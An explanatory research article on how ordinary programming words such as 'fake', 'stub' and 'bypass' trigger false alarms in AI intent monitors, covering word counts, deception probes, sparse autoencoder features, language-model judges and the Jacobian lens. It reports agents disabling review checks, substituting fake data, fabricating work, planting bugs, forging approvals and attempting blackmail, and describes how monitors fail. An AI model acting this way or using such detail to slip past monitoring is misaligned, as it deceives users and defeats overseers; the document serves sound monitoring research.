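# Ordinary programming words as a source of false alarms in monitors of AI intent

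## Which ordinary programming words can look like signs of bad intent?

An AI coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and changes software on its own, sometimes for hours. Few people read everything such an agent does, so developers add automatic monitors. An intent monitor scores an agent's text, actions or activations (the vectors of numbers a language model computes internally at each token) for signs that the agent is working against the wishes of its user or developer. Some of these monitors are concept-based, meaning the score rises when a chosen concept, such as deception, is present in the text or activations. But programmers have long used the language of deception for honest work. A vocabulary confound is a word that raises a monitor's score because it often accompanies bad intent, although it also has a routine innocent use.

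The following test file, invented for illustration, has several of them in about twenty lines.

```python
# tests/test_checkout.py
from datetime import datetime
from shop import Checkout

class FakePaymentGateway:
    """Keeps balances in memory and never contacts a bank."""
    def __init__(self):
        self.balances = {"alice": 100}

    def charge(self, customer, amount):
        if self.balances[customer] < amount:
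            return "declined"
        self.balances[customer] -= amount
        return "approved"

def stub_clock():
    return datetime(2026, 1, 1, 0, 0)

DUMMY_PASSWORD = "not-a-real-password"

def test_new_year_discount():
    shop = Checkout(FakePaymentGateway(), clock=stub_clock, bypass_auth=True)
    shop.login("alice", DUMMY_PASSWORD)
    receipt = shop.buy("teapot", price=50)
    assert receipt.status == "approved"
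    assert receipt.total == 45   # 10% off on 1 January
```

A test file checks that an online shop takes 10% off on New Year's Day. `FakePaymentGateway` replaces the service that would charge a real card. It approves or declines purchases much as a bank would, but moves no money. `stub_clock` always returns midnight on 1 January, so the test gives the same result whatever the date. `DUMMY_PASSWORD` is there because the login function requires a password. Any string will do, since `bypass_auth=True` switches off the login check for this one test, which is about the discount. A competent reviewer would approve the file in a minute or so, but someone who knew these words only from everyday English would see a fake payment service, a false time, a bogus password and a way around authentication.

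### Words from testing

The standard names come from the book *xUnit Test Patterns*, in which Meszaros (2007), in the chapter *Test Double Patterns*, uses "test double" for any stand-in that replaces a real software component during a test. The model is the stunt double in films. Developers use one when the real component is slow, missing or dangerous to run, or when they need a control over its behaviour that the real thing doesn't offer. Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, condensed Meszaros's five kinds into short definitions that programmers still use:

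- A dummy is an object that the test passes around and never uses, usually to fill a parameter list. The password above is one.
- A stub gives canned answers. Meszaros's own example is a clock: a test that expects the display to read "Midnight" almost never passes with the real system clock, so the tester supplies a fixed time.
- A spy is a stub that also records how the program called it. Fowler's example is an email service that counts the messages sent through it.
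- A mock carries expectations, set in advance, about which calls it should receive. If the wrong calls arrive, the test fails.
- A fake has a working implementation with some shortcut that makes it unfit for real use. Fowler mentions a database held in memory; Meszaros's team swapped one in and its tests ran 50 times faster.

In practice, programmers use these terms more loosely. Meszaros warns that people often call a stub, or even a fake, a "mock", and lists "Dummy" as another name for a fake. So a monitor can't rely on the exact word to tell what a piece of code does.

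Textbook descriptions of test doubles are even more likely than their names to cause false alarms. A test double is also called an "Imposter", and Meszaros explains that it has to offer the same interface as the real component "so that the SUT thinks it is the real one" (the SUT is the system under test). A stub that feeds errors into a program to test how it handles them is called a "Saboteur". A search for the concept of deception would match nearly every line of these descriptions, even though they are instructions for careful engineering.

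This vocabulary is also common. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. The monitored systems therefore produce more of this vocabulary than humans do.

`bypass_auth` deserves the longest look of anything in the opening file, because the option has to exist inside the shop's real code for the test to set it. Meszaros calls this "Test Logic in Production" and treats it as a design flaw. If someone later turned the flag on in the live shop, anyone could log in as Alice. The test is harmless, but a reviewer would have a reason other than the wording to pause at that line. Developers can avoid such a flag by using another test double. The Clean Code Blog (2014) gives the example of an `AcceptingAuthorizerFake`, a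 class that lets in anybody whose username is "Bob" but is kept with the tests and never ships.

### Words from security and operating systems

Other areas of software have their own alarming terms. The table shows the routine meaning of the most common ones beside the meaning a monitor might be built to detect.

| Word | Routine meaning | Hostile meaning |
|---|---|---|
| exploit | code or input that shows a flaw is real, so that someone can fix it and check the fix | the same code, aimed at somebody else's system |
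| payload | the content of a message, such as the body of a web request | the part of a malicious program that does the damage |
| inject | to hand a component the parts it needs from outside | to slip commands into a program through its input |
| bypass | to skip a step, such as a cache that might hold stale data | to get around a safeguard |
| kill | to send a signal to a running program, usually to stop it | to harm, or to disable a protective process |
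| orphan | a running program whose parent program has ended | a child without parents |
| trap | a shell command that runs a clean-up step when a script ends or receives a signal | a snare |

A comment such as "trap the exit signal and kill any orphaned children" describes proper cleanup of processes on a server. "Inject" is also common in testing. Meszaros describes stubs that inject values into the program under test, and "dependency injection" is the ordinary term for giving an object the things it depends on from outside, as the opening file does when it passes `FakePaymentGateway` to `Checkout`.

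Security words are harder to judge than the rest. A fake in a test file deceives nobody, and a killed process is only a stopped program, so the innocent and sinister senses of those words refer to different things. But an exploit written by a defender can be identical to one written by a thief. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built training data for a detector that treated purely defensive work, such as writing patches, as always harmless, and worm deployment and credential theft as always harmful. Penetration testing and network scanning counted as harmful only when their purpose was harmful. Judging cases like these requires knowing who is asking and why, because the meaning of the word in context isn't enough.

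### What an intent monitor is for

That detector is a misuse classifier, which scores whether a user is seeking harmful help, rather than a monitor of the AI's own intent. Misuse classifiers belong to a wider family called misuse mitigations, which Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines as techniques that prevent malicious users from carrying out cyberattacks and similar harms with a language model.

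An intent monitor, often a second language model, usually receives an AI agent's task and a record of what the agent did, and returns a verdict on whether the agent acted with bad intent. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts made for testing such monitors, lists the conduct they should catch: sabotage, in which an agent deliberately damages or subverts its work; sandbagging, in which it underperforms on purpose; and exploiting a task in an unintended way, which includes reward hacking, or gaming the grader to earn a passing grade.

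For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research group Transluce had a language model judge 8,600 real coding sessions against written rubrics. One rubric covers whether the agent weakened a check on its own work. In one session, the agent removed a rule requiring someone to review its code, merged the unreviewed code, and put the rule back. That counts as severe. If the user has told the agent to commit its work with the automatic checks off, doing so doesn't count at all. The word "bypass" describes both cases accurately, and the verdict depends on whether the user knowingly gave permission.

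Misuse classifiers and intent monitors should flag different behaviour, as two invented cases show. Suppose a user asks for a program that steals passwords and the agent writes it. A misuse classifier should flag this, even though the agent has been loyal to its user. Now suppose a user asks for the New Year discount and the agent, unable to make the test pass, quietly deletes the test. An intent monitor should flag this, but a misuse classifier should not, because the user did nothing wrong. The boundary is less clear in practice. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests 22 language models as monitors, counts both compliance with harmful requests and attempts to game an evaluation as misbehaviour. Still, a false-alarm figure for one instrument is weak evidence about the other, even where the same words cause false alarms in both.

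### Measuring false alarms

Four numbers describe how well a monitor does. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags. Recall is the share of bad cases that it flags. Yang and colleagues instead report the miss rate, which is one minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, and it matters most to whoever reads the alerts.

The last of the four, AUC, describes the monitor's scores before anyone chooses a threshold for raising an alarm. Google's *ROC and AUC* describes it as the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. AUC doesn't depend on how rare the bad cases are, so a monitor with a high AUC can still produce alerts that are almost all false.

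Suppose a company runs one million agent sessions, 10 of which are sabotage, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90%.

- Of the 10 sabotaged sessions, the monitor flags 9.
- Of the 999,990 benign sessions, it flags 1%, or about 10,000.
- Precision is 9 out of roughly 10,009, or about 0.09%.

Reviewers would read about 1,100 alerts for each real one. At five minutes an alert, that comes to more than 800 hours of work to find nine sessions. The general formula, with *p* for the share of sessions that are bad, *r* for recall and *f* for the FPR, is

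$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising recall to 100% in the example would add one true alarm and leave precision at about 0.1%. For half of the alerts to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine false alarms in a million sessions. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about network security, concluding that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detector of rare events and that the required rate may be unattainably low.

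How serious the false alarm problem is depends heavily on what the monitor is meant to detect. Transluce found severe evasion of checks in 1.9% of the sessions in its public dataset. At that base rate, the same hypothetical monitor would have a precision of about 64%, which is quite usable. However, those sessions were mostly cases of overeager agents cutting corners, and almost half came from a single user. Nobody knows the true rate of deliberate sabotage, and the 10 in a million above is an assumption chosen to show the arithmetic.

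An average FPR can also hide which users get the false alarms. If a tenth of the million sessions involved writing tests, and the vocabulary in those sessions caused every false alarm, an overall FPR of 1% would mean 10% for the people writing tests. A vocabulary confound can concentrate false alarms in this way, and measuring the FPR on conversations about recipes and holiday plans would not detect it.

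### When the word is true evidence

Monitors can't simply ignore these words, because they sometimes correctly describe real wrongdoing. Suppose an agent's task is to connect the shop to an actual bank. The connection keeps failing, so the agent points the live shop at `FakePaymentGateway` and tells its user that payments work. The class is the same one that is in the test file, and "fake" describes it accurately in both places. The two cases differ in where the code runs and what the agent told the user.

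Agents have done much the same with scientific data. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), an account of building agents for the earth sciences, describes agents that responded to failed downloads by filling variables named like climate model output with random numbers. Random stand-in numbers are normal in a test, but here the agents used them in place of real data, presenting some with high confidence and citing real datasets they had not used. The developers now ban synthetic fallbacks and require a tool that cannot reach its source to return a failure and name what is missing.

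*PRBench* (2026), which set agents to reproduce results from published physics papers, found that in several tasks the agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors, and then produced the required data files from hardcoded values or hand-fitted curves, which the instructions explicitly forbade. The paper attributes this partly to agents drifting from their original instructions during long sessions, so these cases may not all have involved a plan to deceive. Honest incompetence can look similar in a test suite. Meszaros describes a common beginner's mistake, which is to write a test that uses a stub in place of the part of the program it is supposed to check. The test passes without showing that the program works, and an agent gaming its grader might write the same test.

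Agents also describe fabricated work in respectable language. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report on two historical texts in which the agent claimed to have catalogued 30 passages in one and 14 in the other "as a robustness check", but its code contained no such catalogue. A language model that graded the report without checking it against the code gave it full marks on every dimension.

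## How does a monitor turn words and concepts into a suspicion score?

An intent monitor usually gives an agent's work a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score can come from a word count, a probe on the model's activations, a labelled feature in those activations, or a second language model's rating. A harmless use of the word "fake" can raise the score under all four methods, though in different ways.

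In one example from the invented shop, the agent does honest work by writing the New Year's Day test file. In another, it dishonestly adds the line `gateway = FakePaymentGateway()` to the live shop and tells the user that payments work. A useful monitor has to give the dishonest work a higher suspicion score.

### Counting words

The simplest monitor counts words from a list. It first splits names at capitals and underscores, so `FakePaymentGateway` becomes "fake payment gateway". With "fake", "stub", "dummy" and "bypass" on the list, the test file scores 7 and the line added to the live shop scores 1. That ranking is backwards, and changing the threshold can't fix it, because any threshold low enough to flag the line in the live shop also flags the test file.

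TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) is a more careful count, which gives extra weight to words that are rare in some reference collection. In a common version, the weight of word *w* in document *d* is

$$\text{weight}(w,d) = n_{w,d} \times \ln\frac{N}{N_w}$$

where $n_{w,d}$ is the number of times the word appears in the document, $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $N_w$ is the number that contain the word. Suppose the collection has 10,000 documents and "fake" appears in 100 of them. Its two appearances in the test file then weigh 2 × ln 100, or about 9.2. The word "return" appears three times in the file, but if 9,000 of the documents contain it, it weighs only about 0.3. A classifier multiplies each weight by a coefficient learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. If "fake" turned up mostly in the bad examples, its coefficient will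 be positive.

A word's weight depends heavily on the reference collection. If the collection contains many test suites, "fake" might appear in a quarter of the documents, and its weight in the test file would drop from 9.2 to 2.8. The classifier could also learn negative coefficients for words such as "test" and "assert", but these would lower the score of sabotage inside a test file just as much.

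Word counts are more useful for checking the training data of other monitors. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted a monitor to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. Their first training examples, generated by a language model, relied too heavily on particular words. They therefore ran a word-count classifier over the examples and removed those whose labels were easy to predict from words like "minor" or "trivial".

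### A linear probe

A linear probe scores activations instead of words. For the activation vector $h_t$ at token *t*, which typically has thousands of entries, the probe computes

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Here *w* is a list of weights, one per entry, and *b* is a constant. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the vector lies along it. The logistic function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe needs little extra computation. This makes activations useful for monitoring in bulk, as Anthropic has done on reinforcement learning transcripts from its Claude Mythos Preview model.

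Developers find *w* by training on examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a widely used recipe based on contrastive pairs:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Present it twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
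3. Record the activations at every token of the statement except the last five, so that the text breaks off before it is clear whether the statement is true.
4. Use logistic regression to choose *w* and *b* so that $\sigma(s_t)$ is close to 1 for tokens recorded under the deceptive instruction and close to 0 for the others.

Both halves of a pair contain the same statement, so the probe can't learn to pick out words in it. This is a real advantage over counting. The difficulty starts when the probe scores text unlike anything in its training. As a simplification, suppose the activation at a token is a sum of parts, including some amount *a* of a vector for the idea of fakery and some amount *c* of a vector for an intention to mislead. Then

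$$w \cdot h = a\,(w \cdot v_{\text{fakery}}) + c\,(w \cdot v_{\text{intent}}) + \dots$$

If $w \cdot v_{\text{fakery}}$ is positive, the word "fake" raises the score even when *c* is zero. Training on statements about whales doesn't push that term to zero, because none of them is an honest statement about a fake. An instruction to play a deceptive person may even activate the model's general representation of fakery, in which case training would increase the term.

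A false alarm is still not certain, because the activation at "Fake" in the test file also depends on the text before it, including the path `tests/test_checkout.py`. The activation will therefore differ from the one at the same word in the live shop, but this helps the probe distinguish the two cases only if the difference has a component along *w*.

Natarajan and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that such probes capture an intention to deceive rather than particular content. They trained 2,000 probes on a 9-billion-parameter model and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of training facts. But this result concerns the effect of training data. Training on facts about whales or cities could produce the same probe, and its scores could still depend on the subject of the text it later evaluates.

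### A feature labelled "deception"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no examples of honesty or deceit. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each feature has a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$, which is zero for most features at most tokens. A language model reads passages where a feature is strong and writes a label for it, such as "deception and betrayal". A monitor can use the feature's strength at each token as a suspicion score. The Jacobian lens also extracts named concepts from activations, by listing the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later.

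With an SAE, an innocent "fake" can cause a false alarm because of how a feature is labelled. Suppose a feature activates strongly on passages about spy novels, forged paintings, phishing emails and mock objects. "Deception" would be a reasonable label, and the feature would also activate on `FakePaymentGateway`. Someone reading the alert would take the label as a statement about the agent's motives, when it only summarises the passages that activate the feature.

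Features labelled as deception can also stay inactive when a model lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put models in a party game where a player with a secret role wins by lying about it. All 38 models lied at least once. Inside a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies, and only a feature about secrecy in interactions activated reliably. In a separate experiment on insider trading, the features that best separated trading from refusing had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", which describe the subject matter. The samples were small, and the researchers call the findings preliminary. Still, a feature that behaved this way could flag the test file and miss the lie about payments.

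SAE features don't seem to add much as inputs to a trained probe either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared them with the ordinary activations of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and found no clear improvement in detecting deception.

### A second language model's rating

In the last design, a language model reads a transcript and gives a rating. The monitors of this kind in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) read a coding agent's transcript up to a given step, without the agent's reasoning or system prompt, and rated how suspicious that step was on a scale from 0 to 100.

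Such a monitor has the best chance of clearing the test file because it can read the folder name, the discount and the assertions. Without that context, the word "fake" can cause a false alarm. Suppose a company saves money by sending the monitor only the changed lines, and one of them is `Checkout(FakePaymentGateway(), clock=stub_clock, bypass_auth=True)`. The monitor then gets a fake payment service and a disabled login check with nothing to explain them. Instructions to look for faking or bypassing can make a false alarm more likely if they don't describe honest uses.

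Ratings also depend on choices unrelated to the agent. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored one fixed set of model responses, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that text monitors and probes performed similarly by AUC. In 14 scenarios where some agents had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task, the strongest text monitor limited to the agent's actions reached 0.977 and the best probe 0.987. The difference was larger at a strict threshold with a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe on one large agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than the main text monitor.

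### From token scores to one verdict

A probe or an SAE feature gives a score for every token, but a reviewer needs one verdict on the whole transcript. Suppose the test file is 300 tokens long, seven tokens ("fake", "stub" and so on) score 0.9, and the rest score 0.02. Common ways of pooling these scores give very different answers.

| Pooling rule | Score for the test file | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
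|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.04 | pass |
| Average of the 10 highest | 0.64 | flag |
| Maximum | 0.90 | flag |

The mean looks best here only because 293 low-scoring tokens dilute seven high-scoring ones. A seven-token lie in a 300-token reply with the same token scores would produce the same three numbers, and the mean would miss it. Long inputs make both misses and false alarms worse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a mean-pooled misuse probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, while one that relied on maxima flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

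The maximum is fragile because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a benign token scores above the threshold, and let a transcript have *T* tokens. If the tokens are independent, the probability that none of them crosses the threshold is $(1-p)^T$, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

A probe that wrongly flags one benign token in a thousand (*p* = 0.001) would flag about 39% of harmless 500-token transcripts (*T* = 500), since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. At 5,000 tokens, it would flag over 99%. To flag only 1% of harmless 500-token transcripts, *p* would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

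Real tokens aren't independent. Neighbouring activations share most of their context, so high scores tend to cluster, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer transcripts. If the false alarms in this example came in bursts of five tokens, about 10% of transcripts would contain a false alarm, instead of 39%. The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every session, but it could be far higher in a session spent writing test doubles.

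The same arithmetic applies to monitors that score whole steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their 1% false positive rate per step. If false alarms were independent across steps, an honest agent that takes 50 steps would have about a 39% chance of triggering at least one.

Averaging only the *k* highest scores is a compromise, since one stray token can't trigger an alarm on its own. McKenzie and colleagues tried a related rule, which averages the scores in a sliding window of 40 tokens and takes the highest average. Both rules reduce false alarms from random noise more than those from vocabulary, because alarming words appear close together, as in the line that creates `Checkout`, which has three.

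*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the plain maximum with reading only the last token of a text, and the maximum did worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10 in AUC. Part of that loss comes from the set-up, because the probes were trained on last tokens but then used to score every token. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the maximum came close to the best methods on one set of medical text, possibly because specific words determined how high the stakes were there.

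Keeping the token scores helps under any pooling rule. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scoring each token before averaging allows a heatmap of the text. A reviewer could then see at once that an alert came from the name of a test double.

### The standard deception probe

Much of the work on deception probes builds on Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B with the contrastive recipe above and averaged its scores over each response. It then tested the probe in more realistic situations, where the model hid insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, or played a character with a reason to lie.

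The probe's AUC on these test sets was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. It did about as well as GPT-4o reading the transcript, although Apollo had spent more effort on refining the probes than on the GPT-4o comparison. A version built on SAE features did somewhat worse on every test.

However, the 1% comes from chat that has nothing to do with deception. Apollo noticed that the probe fired far less on such chat than on its deception scenarios, and suggested that the probe may partly detect "deception-related" text rather than deception. So the 1% doesn't measure how often the probe would flag honest work full of fakes. None of the scenarios had an agent writing a test suite.

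Apollo Research documented several kinds of error. The probe sometimes fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. In the shop, it would fire when the agent writes, "I connected the live shop to the fake gateway and told you payments worked. That was wrong." A reviewer might welcome this alert, since it leads to real misconduct, but using the score to penalise a model in training would discourage confessions. In other cases, the token scores were sensible but averaging them led to the wrong classification. A few honest responses also set off the probe for no reason Apollo could identify.

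Gupta and colleagues looked for more such errors by running Apollo's probes on text that contained falsehoods but no attempt to fool anyone. In one test, an actor rehearsing a scene recites an invented excuse about a grandmother's surgery. False positive rates were between 87% and 100% on recitals, sarcasm and a game of "wrong answers only". They stayed below 36% on translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines, so the probes weren't simply matching content. These figures apply only to two probes on one model, but a test double resembles the actor's line in that everyone involved knows it isn't real.

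The probe may also have learned something other than honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. Across such cases, their replica of Apollo's contrastive probe had an AUC of 0.17 for ranking the true answer as the more honest one. It mostly favoured whichever answer followed the instructions.

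A high AUC on agents' work doesn't guarantee good recall at a low false positive rate, either. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests agents that use tools under pressure. A linear probe in the paper detected falsification with an AUC of 0.979, which is within Apollo's range. The probe caught 56.8% of the bad cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

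### Transfer between datasets

A monitor has to work on kinds of deception that its developers didn't train it on. A researcher outside Apollo tested this in August 2026 on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using Apollo's role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets. For each model, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, for 30 tests in all.

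The probes had an average AUC between 0.88 and 0.91 on unseen examples from the dataset they were trained on. On the other datasets the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging, with an AUC between 0.157 and 0.273, meaning they consistently gave honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones. Reversing the scores would have helped, but people would have needed labelled examples of the new kind of deception to know that.

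Formatting may explain part of this. The role-playing examples are free dialogue, while the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers. Even the 1-billion-parameter model's probe separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly when trained on the sandbagging dataset, which suggests the text contains an easy shortcut.

The test doesn't show that probes on larger models fail in the same way. The researcher reproduced Apollo's published AUCs exactly from its released scores, and those results still hold for the 70-billion-parameter model. The small models were processing responses that the large model had written, so their activations came from reading the large model's lies. Their probes were also trained on the deception datasets themselves, whereas Apollo's main probe was trained on contrastive pairs. Size probably matters too, since Hollinsworth and colleagues found that every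 type of probe they tried did far worse on the smallest model in each family. The evidence of false alarms on a large model comes from Gupta and colleagues, who found that actors and sarcastic speakers set off probes on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama that Apollo used.

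## What does it mean when "fake" shows up inside a model that is writing code?

A probe turns an activation into a number, so a reviewer who gets an alert can't see what set it off. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a list of words instead. In one experiment, a model with a history of cheating on programming tasks received an ordinary coding request, and "fake" and "secretly" rose to the top of the list before the model had written any code. The lens might therefore offer a way to read intent without labelled examples of deceit, but an honest agent writing `FakePaymentGateway` for the invented shop could produce "fake" too, just because the word is part of the name.

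### How the lens produces a list of words

A language model keeps a vector at each token, and every layer in the model reads and updates it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores. Vectors in the middle layers are harder to interpret because they aren't yet in the form that $W_U$ is meant to convert.

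The lens estimates how a change to a middle vector would carry through to the end. Suppose a researcher raises one entry of the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ by 0.01, and one entry of the final vector at a later token $t'$ rises by 0.02. The ratio, 2, is one entry in a table of derivatives known as a Jacobian, which has an entry for every such pairing. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of positions where $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

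$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by that matrix and then treat the result as if it had come out of the last layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. Sorting the vocabulary by probability gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output.

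The averaging removes effects specific to one text and keeps the general tendency. Because the average includes later tokens, the list can contain words that the model would say only if asked, and may never say. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just predict the next token. The team therefore reads the layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, which it calls the workspace.

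Editing the activations showed that these words can affect the answer. When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the list although it is nowhere in the text. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

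But a word can also appear without affecting what the model does. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the list whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. Similarly, "fake" could appear in the list without influencing the code.

Apart from the rescaling, the lens score for a word is the dot product of the activation and a fixed vector for that word. A monitor that watches for "fake" is therefore a linear probe whose direction comes from the word itself instead of from examples of honesty and deceit. It is designed to detect the idea of fakery, which a probe trained on contrastive pairs might pick up by accident.

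### The reward-hacking experiment

Gurnee et al. tested the lens on a model that their colleagues had deliberately taught to cheat. They compared four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

| Checkpoint | Training | Deception words at the start of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | ordinary supervised training | essentially none |
| After documents | added synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks | substantial |
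| After coding practice | added reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the model learned to cheat often | highest |
| After safety training | added training on human preferences to correct its behaviour | lower, but still present |

The last checkpoint behaved well in ordinary chat but still misbehaved when working as a coding agent.

Each checkpoint received 40 coding prompts. In half of them, the user asked for a function for their own system and mentioned no tests. In the other half, the user showed a test function and asked for code that would pass it. The researchers counted how often words from a fixed list ("fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and variants) appeared among the ten highest-ranked words, and summed the counts across the workspace layers. They did this just before the reply, at a forced first word "I", and over the first 20 tokens the model wrote freely,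 where they averaged the counts.

One prompt asked for a program to validate credit card numbers with the Luhn algorithm, a standard arithmetic check. At the forced "I", the clean baseline's list included words such as "code", "request" and "prompt". The lists of the other three checkpoints included "fake", "secretly", "fraud", "trick", "hidden" and "deliberately". The clean model didn't produce "fraud" when given the same prompt, even though the word is naturally associated with credit cards. Across all 40 prompts, the difference was clearest at the forced "I" and weaker over the first 20 tokens. No checkpoint showed the signal on prompts unrelated to coding.

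In its summary for general readers, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) treats these words as evidence of the model's malicious goal. That is less certain because the words already appeared in the second checkpoint, which had trained on documents about cheating but had not yet practised it in reinforcement learning. The documents may have given the model a disposition to cheat, or they may have taught it to associate coding requests with cheating. In either case, the words would be useful for detecting that something odd had happened in training, but only a disposition would justify reading "fake" as a sign of what the model is about to do.

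### What the clean baseline leaves open

The paper doesn't report whether any of the 40 prompts contained a test double. Half of them mention no tests, and the other half include a test function, which may be only a few plain assertions. If none contained a test double, the clean baseline still shows that a coding request, even one with a test, isn't enough to bring up "fake", so the monitor doesn't fire on all programming. But it doesn't show what the lens would list if a prompt asked for a `FakePaymentGateway`.

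The sample is also small. Even if the monitor had flagged none of the 40 prompts, its true false positive rate on prompts of this kind could be as high as 7%, because a monitor with that rate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 40. For the 20 prompts that showed a test, the rate could be as high as 14% by the same calculation.

A reading at the forced "I" comes before the agent has written any code, and the longest reading covers only 20 tokens. In the shop's test file, 20 tokens would cover roughly the file name and the imports, ending just before the fake gateway. A monitor that runs throughout a session would process far more of this vocabulary than the experiment's readings covered.

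To fill the gap, someone would have to test both the clean model and the cheating model on prompts that call for test doubles. If the clean model then produced as many deception words as the cheating one, no threshold on the count could separate them. The word list might also need changing, since "hidden" is a common term in code for web forms and neural networks.

### The same word in other transcripts

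Elsewhere in the paper, "fake" appears in the lens for several unrelated reasons.

| Situation | Words in the lens | What was fake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fails to find a bug in an operating system kernel and decides to plant one | panic, fake | the bug |
| Opus 4.6 has a second agent, under its control, approve an action and presents the approval as a human's | fake, fraud, unsafe | the approval |
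| Claude Opus 4.5 reads search results that an auditor has fabricated | fake, injection, fraud, poison | somebody else's text |
| Sonnet 4.5 reads emails in a staged test that tempts it to commit blackmail | fake, fictional | the whole situation |

The planted bug is the strongest example in favor of using the lens to monitor intent. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. But it stayed in the list while the model went back and forth between planting the bug and making one more honest attempt, so even here the word didn't show which the model would choose.

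"Fake" and "fraud" appear together in both the false approval case, where the model was deceiving someone, and the fabricated search results case, where someone was trying to deceive the model. An alert containing only those two words would look the same in both cases. In the search case, the model also ignored the results without telling the user that they looked suspicious, and reported research progress that it had made up. A reviewer who followed the alert would find real misconduct, but the word "fake" probably referred to the search results.

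In the blackmail test, "fake" was associated with good behaviour, so a monitor that treated it as a sign of bad intent would have been wrong. Gurnee and colleagues collected words that seemed to mark the scenario as artificial, including "fake", "mock", "dummy", "sham", "simulate" and "testing". Several of these are also common names for test doubles. When they removed the corresponding directions from the model's activations, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

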